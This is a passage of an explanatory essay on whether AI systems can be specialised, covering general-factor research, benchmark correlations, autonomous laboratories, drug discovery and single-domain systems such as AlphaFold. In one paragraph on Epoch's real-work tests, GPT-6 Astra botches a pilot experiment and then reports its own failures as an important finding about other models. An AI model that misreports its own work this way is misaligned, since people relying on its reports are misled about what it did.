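Spearman also had a way to check whether one factor was enough. If the school subjects share only one factor, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with that factor. So the Classics–French correlation times the English–maths correlation (0.53) should equal Classics–English times French–maths (0.52) and Classics–maths times French–English (0.47). The three products agree fairly well for a sample of 33 boys. Psychologists have since found a general factor in hundreds of larger data sets, though it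 usually accounts for less than half of the variance when the tests are diverse.

The table doesn't show what causes the factor. Spearman imagined a kind of mental energy that every subject draws on. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that many small, independent abilities would give the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 of them and each test uses 60, picked at random. Two tests will then share 36 on average, and their scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6, although no single ability is used in every test. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that a general factor can also appear if abilities start out independent and help each other grow, as reading and vocabulary do. A healthy child at a good school will also do better in every subject, for reasons that have little to do with how the mind works.

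These explanations have very different consequences for a specialist. If Thomson's small abilities are the cause, a system that had mastered one of the tests would already have 36 of the 60 abilities it needed for another. These abilities are similar to the shared subproblems in Yudkowsky's argument. If good schooling is the cause, the school could drop French and the maths marks might not change.

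### One ability without the others

Savants are people with one outstanding skill and serious difficulty with most other things. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could get by in more than fifteen languages but lived in sheltered accommodation because he couldn't look after himself. So at least some very high abilities don't require average ability elsewhere. But savant skills cluster in areas such as music, drawing, mental arithmetic and naming the weekday of any date, and none of the famous cases did original research in a science. Savants are therefore better evidence that an AI could excel only at calculation than that it could be expert only in chemistry.

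Brain damage can also impair some abilities while sparing others. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of both temporal lobes. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet his IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men whose brain injuries left them unable to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do subtraction and sums with brackets, where order matters just as much. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985) described an accountant who kept a high IQ after surgery for a tumour behind his forehead, but then went bankrupt in a foolish business venture and could not hold a job. His case is perhaps the most encouraging for anyone who wants an AI that is good at science but bad at strategy.

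All of these patients had learned their skills before their injuries. Their cases show that one ability can survive the loss of another, but not whether someone could learn the first without the second. Some injuries also impair abilities broadly. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients and found that damage to a particular set of frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of general problem-solving ability, while damage elsewhere did not.

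Training studies address the question more directly, because they change one ability and check whether another changes too. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) had a student practise repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by recoding them as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall only about six.

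In a trial funded by England's Education Endowment Foundation, half of 100 primary schools gave their nine- and ten-year-olds up to 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, those pupils were no better at maths than pupils in the other schools, despite chess's reputation for training the mind in general. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications on working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. People got better at similar memory tasks, but they showed no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic over comparison groups that had also done some kind of training.

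Different abilities correlate strongly in people, but practising one usually does little for the others. Broad training, such as schooling, has wider effects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of school adds between one and five IQ points.

Training a machine in one science could improve its abilities in other fields, even if chess lessons don't improve a child's maths. A child who starts chess lessons already has years of experience with planning, language and other people, on top of whatever separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's. If chess and maths share a great deal, the child may have learned the shared part long before the first lesson, so the lessons add only what is specific to chess. An untrained neural network has no such head start. To learn chemistry, it would also have to learn what chemistry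 shares with other fields, and it could then use that knowledge in them.

### The same analysis on AI models

An IQ score is informative about a person's other abilities because psychologists have measured how the two correlate in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this link holds, at best, in one species. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but this does not imply that they can cope with a wide range of real situations. A commenter on the 2014 forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly suggested that the general factor in human intelligence may be a correlation between specialised parts of the brain, which AI systems need not share.

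AI models also have a general factor. David Ilić (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 language models on a public leaderboard, along with a smaller set of 88, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. He and Gilles Gignac repeated the analysis in 2024 with a more carefully selected set of 591 models and 12 tests, and again found that scores rose and fell together. In the same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined 77 models from 21 families. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Those models now look weak, and most of the tests consisted of short questions with known answers.

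The most thorough recent work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. In one analysis, Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73, which means that model rankings on two typical benchmarks share about 53% of their variance. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, although the methods notes reverse these two numbers. The gap is small either way, so a coding test predicts how models rank in maths about as well as another maths test does.

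Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. METR's Time Horizons benchmark, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Any sensible test would rank those two in the same order because, as Epoch AI notes, models separated by years differ on almost any task. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. When a benchmark covers only models from the last year or so, its results can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

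### What is left after the first factor

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined whether benchmark scores reflect anything beyond the single number. Of the 39 benchmarks in the index, the analysis kept those created since 2023, and it included only models with at least eight scores (the write-up does not give the number of models). The first component accounted for about half of the variance, much less than in the earlier studies, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

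Even that may be an overestimate, because most models had taken only some of the tests and the analysis filled each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores. These estimates therefore fitted the pattern of the model's other scores, which probably makes the data look simpler than they are.

The second component was barely larger than those found in random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

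The analysis describes two worlds that could have produced the first factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. A developer in the contingent world could build a specialist by skipping most of that work, but adding persuasion later would take nearly as much work as including it from the start, whereas in the deep world it would take almost none.

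Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch AI was right not to make much of this, since the component barely rises above noise. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also fits the contingent world, but they might spend heavily even if the data improved other abilities too.

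### How uneven are current models?

A year later the same two companies still have recognisable strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law and chip design. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

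These gaps are small compared with recent progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. At that rate, the three-point gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on software engineering equals about two months of progress.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is much wider. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) graded AI output on real tasks from their own organisation by the standards they apply to staff. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then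 reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two highest-scoring models on the capabilities index, so even the best benchmark scores don't guarantee work an employer would accept.

The result is weaker evidence that models are incapable than it seems, because the researchers had removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, they will tend to fail the ones that remain. Models are also getting better at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more real projects than their predecessors to a standard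 that a paying client would accept, in fields such as architecture and video.

In the same months, such models were producing new mathematics and physics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, adds that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A human mathematician of that calibre who couldn't plan a small experiment or lay out a readable chart would be very unusual.

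The models really are better at science than at practical judgement, which is the kind of gap that advocates of specialised AI would like. But they are far from specialised, since they are also among the best programmers and persuaders available. Their weak spots are problems developers haven't fixed yet rather than limits anyone imposed, and the charting task shows how quickly one can disappear.

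### Why correlations can't settle it

Suppose that a dozen developers each train a model, and that chemistry and persuasion share no skills, so training in one doesn't improve the other. Every developer wants a model that can do both, so each splits its effort equally between the two. Four developers have the resources for 10 units of effort per subject, four for 20 and four for 30. A model's score in each subject equals the effort plus or minus 5 points of luck, and luck in chemistry is unrelated to luck in persuasion.

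| Effort per subject | Scores of the four models (chemistry, persuasion) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (5, 5), (5, 15), (15, 5), (15, 15) |
| 20 | (15, 15), (15, 25), (25, 15), (25, 25) |
| 30 | (25, 25), (25, 35), (35, 25), (35, 35) |

Within each row the correlation is exactly zero. Across all twelve models, the variance from effort is 66.7 and the variance from luck is 25, so the correlation is 66.7/(66.7 + 25), or 0.73. This is also the median correlation that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks. In a principal component analysis of these models, the first component would explain 86% of the variance, and someone might well call it "general capability".

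With real models, researchers can try to remove the effect of effort by comparing only those that used similar amounts of computation. This helps, but it can also hide a real connection between abilities, because an ability that every model has to the same degree can't correlate with anything. Every competitive runner has a heart, for example, so having one doesn't correlate with race results. All leading models train on text from nearly every field, so they may all have acquired the same general abilities. The remaining differences between models would then look independent across fields, even if no model could do chemistry without those general abilities.

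Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers never worked on, to see whether the general factor still predicts the scores. It adds that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks would count as unusual.

Testing whether two abilities are separable requires changing one, either through training or by altering a finished model, and measuring the other. In the example, a thirteenth developer could spend 30 units on chemistry and nothing on persuasion. The new model will score about 30 in chemistry either way. It will score about zero in persuasion if the two skills are independent, and about 30 if one underlying ability produced both columns of the table. The first twelve models fit both explanations equally well, so adding more models like them would not show which is right.

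## How much breadth does the physical world demand of a scientist?

A model trained only on chemistry might be hopeless at persuasion, as its developer intended, but also useless as a chemist. Some tasks need only a small, fixed stock of knowledge, but others repeatedly require knowledge from outside the field, and a system that knows only one field will get stuck on them however well it knows that field.

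How much a Go player needs to know depends on whether Go is treated as a logical game or as an event in the physical world. In the logical game, only the rules and the position on the board determine the best move, so AlphaGo didn't need to know anything else. But its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul was also a physical event. The result depended on the computers running the program, the engineers maintaining them, the prize money, Lee's pride and how well he had slept. Each of these gives a player another way to win, and each requires knowledge of a different field. Yudkowsky, who draws this contrast, points out that knowledge of one field is often useless without knowledge of another. For example, knowing how to use a telephone to wake Lee won't help you win unless you also know that tired people play worse.

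Scientific tasks range from ones like the logical game to ones like the actual match. A formal proof is like the logical game, since a computer can check every step and its validity doesn't depend on suppliers or patients. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, as AlphaFold does, is nearly as self-contained. Curing a disease is much more like the match in Seoul, though without an opponent trying to win. The treatment has to work in real bodies, a factory has to produce it, and patients have to take it. A problem at any stage can ruin the project.

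### The case for breadth

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) argue that science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer demands a lot of breadth. They try to establish what such a project requires before arguing for their main conclusion, that an AI able to carry it out would be dangerous.

One argument for breadth starts with how people would describe the task to the AI. You can get someone to bake a cake by giving them a recipe, or you can ask for a cake and let them work out the steps. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer, so we can only give the AI a test of success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. The AI has to find the steps itself, and they could belong to any field.

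An AI scientist will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. In Gillen and Barnett's example, the designer of a fusion rocket has to test the steel and, if it is bad, renegotiate with the supplier or find another one. A programmer may trace a strange fault to the hardware. A mathematician may have to invent new notation before anyone else can follow a result. Preparing an answer to every possible obstacle would be enormously wasteful. If a project might meet any of a million obstacles and meets 50, 99.995% of the prepared answers go unused. The preparation also fails as soon as an entirely new kind of obstacle turns up. It takes less effort to build a system that works out what to do when it sees the problem.

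Finally, the AI has to learn during the project, because some of the facts and skills it needs don't exist yet. Physicists at Los Alamos in the 1940s developed Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult quantities by random sampling, because they needed them for weapons calculations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on the fact that some squid have nerve fibres thick enough to hold an electrode when they worked out how nerve cells carry signals.

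The squid example supports breadth less than it seems to. Hodgkin and Huxley needed only one fact from zoology, which a zoologist could tell them in a sentence, so they didn't have to be good zoologists themselves. Skills are harder to pass on than facts, but the skills in these examples are mostly mathematical and technical. Only the rocket designer has to deal with people, and a purchasing department could do that. So Gillen and Barnett give good reasons to expect a research project to need many fields, but weaker reasons to expect a single system to need them all.

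They consider whether people could fill the gaps. A supervisor who decides what the AI should learn next has to understand both the research problem and what the AI is missing, which may be impossible in a field that no human understands. If the supervisor teaches the AI whatever it asks for, the AI is effectively directing its own education.

### How much faster should the research go?

Much of this argument depends on how fast people want the research to go. Gillen and Barnett are thinking of an AI that makes research about 30 times faster. Suppose that the AI does a share p of the work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

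1 / (1 − p)

An AI that does half of a project's work doubles its speed, and one that does 80% makes it five times as fast. For a thirtyfold gain, the AI has to do about 97% of the work, which leaves people two minutes out of every hour. The AI then has to deal with the steel supplier too, because even a few phone calls would use up people's remaining time.

Gillen and Barnett do a similar calculation for a research assistant that completes four hours' worth of work at a time. To get a thirtyfold gain, someone who works 12 hours a day has to hand out 90 of these tasks a day, or one every eight minutes, and can't understand what comes back. For a threefold gain, the same person hands out nine tasks a day and has 80 minutes for each, which is demanding but doable.

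A specialist AI that triples the speed of research can therefore leave a third of the work to people, including nearly everything that involves other people. Gillen and Barnett accept in a footnote that AI can be useful and safe on tasks without the properties they describe, though they don't think such systems could speed up research dramatically. In many sciences a thirtyfold speedup is out of reach anyway, because even a broader AI would not make cells grow faster or shorten a twelve-week drug trial.

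### An assistant that never leaves the desk

One reader replied in the discussion of the report that an AI could do a great deal of science without the real-world parts, by thinking up theories and leaving the experiments to people. The reader compared this to chess, which a program can play well without considering anything beyond the board. In the same way, developers could train an AI to produce designs that are good by scientific criteria, whatever happens to the designs afterwards.

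One of the report's authors agreed that this could work for formal proofs, but not for rockets. A good rocket design has to work when somebody builds it, so the AI has to consider, for instance, whether the metal will have weak spots after a factory shapes it. The author and the reader then discussed a compromise in which the AI judges its designs inside a simplified, hypothetical world. The reader suggested leaving out of this world such things as the risk that political opponents would block construction.

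The debate was mainly about whether an AI scientist would develop dangerous goals, but it also helps answer the question of breadth. The example of weak spots in metal doesn't count against a specialist that covers the physical side of engineering. Weak spots are a matter for materials science, and an AI can know all about them without knowing anything about the people in the factory.

Leaving something out of the AI's hypothetical world doesn't remove it from the real one, though. If the supplier delivers poor steel, the rocket fails, and somebody else has to find out why. The AI can still help if that person can translate the problem into its terms, for example by telling it to assume steel that is 20% weaker. Another reader added that a sketch for expert engineers to develop requires far less of the AI than instructions so complete that an average team could launch the rocket on its first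 attempt.

### A world in nearly separate parts

Such translations work surprisingly often, and the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a possible reason in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example is a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let Tᵢ be the temperature of cubicle i, and rᵢⱼ the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. Then

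dTᵢ/dt = Σ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other cubicles j.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, and r is 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between cubicles in different rooms. One room's cubicles start at 30° and 20°, the other's at 15° and 5°. After three hours, the 10° gap inside each room has shrunk to about 0.02°, but the gap between the two rooms' averages has only fallen from 15° to 13.3°. That gap takes about four days to fall below 0.3°.

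Simon concluded that each room behaves almost independently of the other in the short run, and that in the long run the other room matters only through its average temperature, which one thermometer can measure. If nature is like this, a specialist can study one field in detail and get a single number from specialists in neighbouring fields. A chemist designing a pill doesn't need to know much physiology if a physiologist can say that the molecule should last eight hours in the blood.

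Simon noted that hardly any of the systems we can imagine are nearly decomposable, but many systems in nature are. Physics has some extreme cases. Breaking a typical chemical bond takes about 4 electronvolts of energy, while pulling a particle out of an atomic nucleus usually takes about 8 million. Because of this gap, which physicists call a separation of scales, chemical reactions leave nuclei unchanged, and for most purposes a chemist needs to know only the charge and mass of each nucleus.

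In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that describing large collections of particles also requires new concepts, which we can't in practice work out from the laws for single particles. He compared ammonia with sugar. An ammonia molecule, a pyramid of four atoms, turns itself inside out some 30 billion times a second. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms obeys the same laws but stays left- or right-handed. Chemists therefore need the concept of handedness to describe sugar, although the basic laws wouldn't have led them to expect it.

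Anderson's argument suggests that a complete understanding of molecules would not bring an understanding of cells, let alone of people. This is good news for anyone who wants to confine an AI to one science, but it also makes some research harder for a specialist. A drug, for example, is a molecule that acts on a protein, which affects a cell, an organ and finally a patient. Somebody on the project has to know the concepts at each of those levels.

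Near-decomposability also seems to work less well for societies than for molecules. Simon applied it to organisations, where people deal mostly with their own department, and to the economy, except for consumer spending, which affects almost every industry. The blog essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his account of social life significantly incomplete because he never incorporated later work on complex adaptive systems, in which many actors keep adjusting to each other. The parts of research that involve patients, rivals and officials are probably the hardest to reduce to a single number.

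### Human specialists

Human scientists have become more specialised over time. The economist Benjamin Jones attributes this to a "burden of knowledge": as a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, so they study longer, choose narrower subjects and rely more on colleagues. In 2009, he reported these trends in American patent records, with inventors getting their first patent at a later age, switching fields less often and working in larger teams. He, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi had earlier found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000.

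If people can do excellent science while knowing almost nothing about most scientific fields, perhaps an AI can too. A crystallographer can have a distinguished career without learning how to run a drug trial, since other people do that.

But even the narrowest human specialist has an ordinary adult's general competence. The crystallographer can read a supplier's email, explain a result to a doctor, and notice that a colleague is too embarrassed to admit a mistake. Teams of specialists work because every member has these abilities, and patent records don't show how a team would manage without them. Jones's findings are good evidence that a scientist needs little *advanced* knowledge of other fields, but not that a scientist could do without general competence.

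Laboratory instruments may be a better comparison. A DNA sequencer does one job far better than any person and has no general competence. Scientists have built whole fields around sequencers, but people choose the samples, prepare them and decide what the results mean. A confined AI could be extremely useful in the same way, as long as people didn't expect it to behave like a colleague.

### A drug against one protein

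Drug discovery shows how much of this surrounding work there is. Suppose an AI specializes in how proteins and small molecules bind and react, and its owners want a drug that acts on one protein.

| Step | Knowledge it needs | Inside the domain? | Can people or instruments supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | What drives the disease, and what others have already tried | Mostly no | Yes, the answer is the name of a protein |
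| Finding its structure | The protein's shape and pockets | Yes | Yes, with X-ray crystallography or a structure predictor |
| Designing the molecule | Binding, solubility, and how the body breaks the molecule down | Mostly yes | Only slowly, and this is the job the AI is for |
| Synthesis | Reactions, ingredients, equipment | Reactions yes, the rest no | Yes, chemists can make it and report problems |
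| Assay (a test of what the molecule does) | How enzymes, cells and animals respond | Partly | Yes, as measurements |
| Reading flawed data | Everything that could have gone wrong | Partly | Only if someone notices the flaw |
| Designing the trial | Medicine, statistics, ethics, how patients behave | No | Yes, but it takes many experts |
| Regulation | Law, and what officials will accept | No | Yes |

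People can supply most of the knowledge outside the domain, often in very compact form. The main exception is flawed data. Some molecules clump together in the test tube and trap the enzyme, which makes them look like good drugs when they aren't. A chemistry specialist could learn to suspect this and repeat the test with detergent, which breaks up the clumps, but it would find it much harder to work out that a new technician had loaded the plate back to front.

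The development of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows which of these steps AI has done. The disease scars the lungs, and untreated patients typically live for two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine developed the drug and credits AI with choosing the target and designing the molecule.

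To choose a target, a platform called PandaOmics ranked genes by how promising they looked, using data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to certain kinds of enzyme that small molecules can reach and that others had not already explored for the disease. An enzyme called TNIK ranked first. This step required a lot of breadth, including some knowledge of what other scientists were working on. A system confined to chemistry could manage without that breadth if someone else told it to target TNIK.

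A second platform, Chemistry42, designed the molecules. It started from crystal structures of TNIK that other scientists had published. People chose which pocket of the enzyme to target, specified a bond the molecule should form there, and asked for a part that would reach into a cavity at the back, so that the drug would be less likely to affect similar enzymes. Chemists then made and tested the most promising candidates. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Another round of design fixed these problems, which all fell within or close to the domain.

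Getting from the search for a target to a molecule ready for formal safety testing took about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Testing in humans was slower. Ren and colleagues report a trial in 78 healthy volunteers and a separate one in China. In the next trial, 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the highest-dose group, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by 98.4 millilitres on average. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a phase III trial in July, and the first patient received a dose in September.

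Even the safety results from the 71 patients take some medical judgement to interpret. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that the highest-dose group had no serious adverse events related to the treatment, while *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity among the drug's rare adverse events. The statements are compatible, but someone has to decide which events count as serious and which the drug caused, and knowing how the molecule binds to TNIK isn't enough to decide either.

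The choice of target is also riskier than it looks in the table. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only test complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. A binding test is like a click, because chemists learn from it within days whether a change to the molecule helped. The choice of target gets no such feedback until patients take the drug, and Ren and colleagues point out that a wrong target often leads to failure in phase II, years later. A chemistry specialist could therefore design a perfect molecule for the wrong protein and have no way of finding out before the trials.

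### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

Some recent systems also take over the cycle of planning experiments, running them and reading the results. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's general model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, February 2026) to find a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell contents, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, software checked that the robots could carry them out, and the robots mixed the ingredients and measured the yield. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round.

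The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one produced the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

People still did much of the work. They wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and improved the DNA and cell extract along the way. GPT-5 detected early on that identical mixtures gave yields that varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff, who knew the equipment, then diluted some ingredients and changed others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17%.

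Another source of error was the laboratory's schedule, which had nothing to do with biochemistry. The mixtures were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but some stayed in for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. A specialist in biochemistry couldn't have predicted these delays, but it wouldn't have needed to, because the software could report the actual time for each plate. From the fourth of six rounds, GPT-5 received these times, along with internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Results improved sharply, but Smith and colleagues had also introduced better DNA and cell extract by then, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's wider access to information.

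GPT-5's breadth was clearly useful. It read the literature, wrote code to analyse the data and suggested more than 20 new ingredients, several of which were in the best recipes. But Smith and colleagues did not compare GPT-5 with a narrow system given the same plates. The software let GPT-5 choose only the amounts of listed ingredients, and researchers had already used ordinary machine learning on similar problems. A narrow system might have found many of the same recipes, though it would have needed chemists to suggest the new ingredients.

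Other automated laboratories divide the work in a similar way. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where large language models choose and interpret experiments on yeast, while people set the research priorities and judge the wider significance of the results. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the robots in the middle of the night. The system then alerts a sleeping student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

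A person with ordinary common sense can often deal with these interruptions in minutes. The A-Lab's most embarrassing failure was in materials science itself. In 2023, its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days, but they later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Knowing more about suppliers, schedules or people would not have helped the system answer those questions.

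## What have single-domain systems achieved, and when do general models overtake them?

GPT-5 could help run a laboratory because it had trained on text about nearly everything. But some of AI's best scientific results have come from systems that learned from a single kind of data and can't read text. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such specialists to beat general systems. They point to biology, where a generalist organism copes with many environments but isn't ideally suited to any, and to markets, where competition eliminates companies that do their main job badly. In practice, specialists have kept their lead in some fields and lost it within months in others.

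### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades and placed in a public archive. To predict a new shape, it first collects similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a matching mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. A neural network uses these clues to predict the coordinates of the atoms and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (John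 Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind contest on newly solved proteins, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. People still choose which protein to study and do experiments when the details matter. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even high-confidence ones were sometimes wrong. A prediction also usually shows only one fixed shape, while many proteins work by changing shape.

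Developers can adapt AlphaFold to related questions in biology with fairly little effort. Jun Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it to judge whether swapping one amino acid for another is likely to cause disease, and their version classified 89% of the 71 million possible swaps in human proteins. Nobody has reported trying to teach AlphaFold persuasion, but its existing training probably wouldn't help.

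### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on a reconstruction of several decades of global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Given the current state of the atmosphere, the model predicts dozens of possible outcomes for up to 15 days ahead, including each storm's path, size and wind speed.

AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted storms' strength about equally well.

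The center's forecasters weigh the model against other tools and issue the warnings. The AI model also depends heavily on older science. It learned from the reconstruction of past weather, which meteorologists made by running a conventional physics-based model over old observations, so its training data already reflected the laws of physics.

### Geometry

AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Its symbolic engine, an ordinary program, applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until nothing new follows. When the engine gets stuck, a small language model suggests something to add to the diagram.

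Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine can't prove this from the triangle alone. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then deduces that the three sides of triangle ABD match those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the two angles are equal.

Trieu Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the language model from scratch on 100 million artificial proofs. To make these proofs, they had a program draw random diagrams, let the engine deduce whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If a proof used a point that was in neither the problem nor the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful point to add.

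AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. It combines a deduction engine with a language model that suggests additions to the diagram, such as new points. The engine alone solved 14. When Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4, then the best-known general model, suggest the additions instead, the score rose only to 15. People had to translate every problem into the system's own notation, which has fewer than 800 symbols and can't express most other mathematics or any other subject.

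Broad training did not help much in the successor system either. Yuri Chervonyi and colleagues (2025) trained two language models of the same size on artificial geometry proofs, one from scratch and one that had already trained on general mathematical text. The model with broader training made fewer errors at first, but the two were equally good after training on 200 billion text fragments of these proofs.

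### Genomes

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is built like a language model but trained on DNA. Garyk Brixi and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, without labels showing which stretches were genes.

When the trained Evo 2 model assigns a mutation a very low probability, the mutation is often harmful, presumably because evolution has tended to remove such changes. Its developers report that it distinguished harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. It can also generate new DNA. Samuel King and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. People chose the virus to imitate, set the design requirements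 and did all the laboratory work.

The largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, about twenty times the threshold in the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The rule excludes it only because it generates DNA rather than language or pictures. Evidently, a developer can use a great deal of computation to train a system in one domain without making it competent in others.

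### Why these systems succeed

Each of the four systems answers only one form of question. AlphaFold always predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and the hurricane model always predicts next week's weather from today's. An unexpected obstacle can make an answer wrong without changing the kind of answer required.

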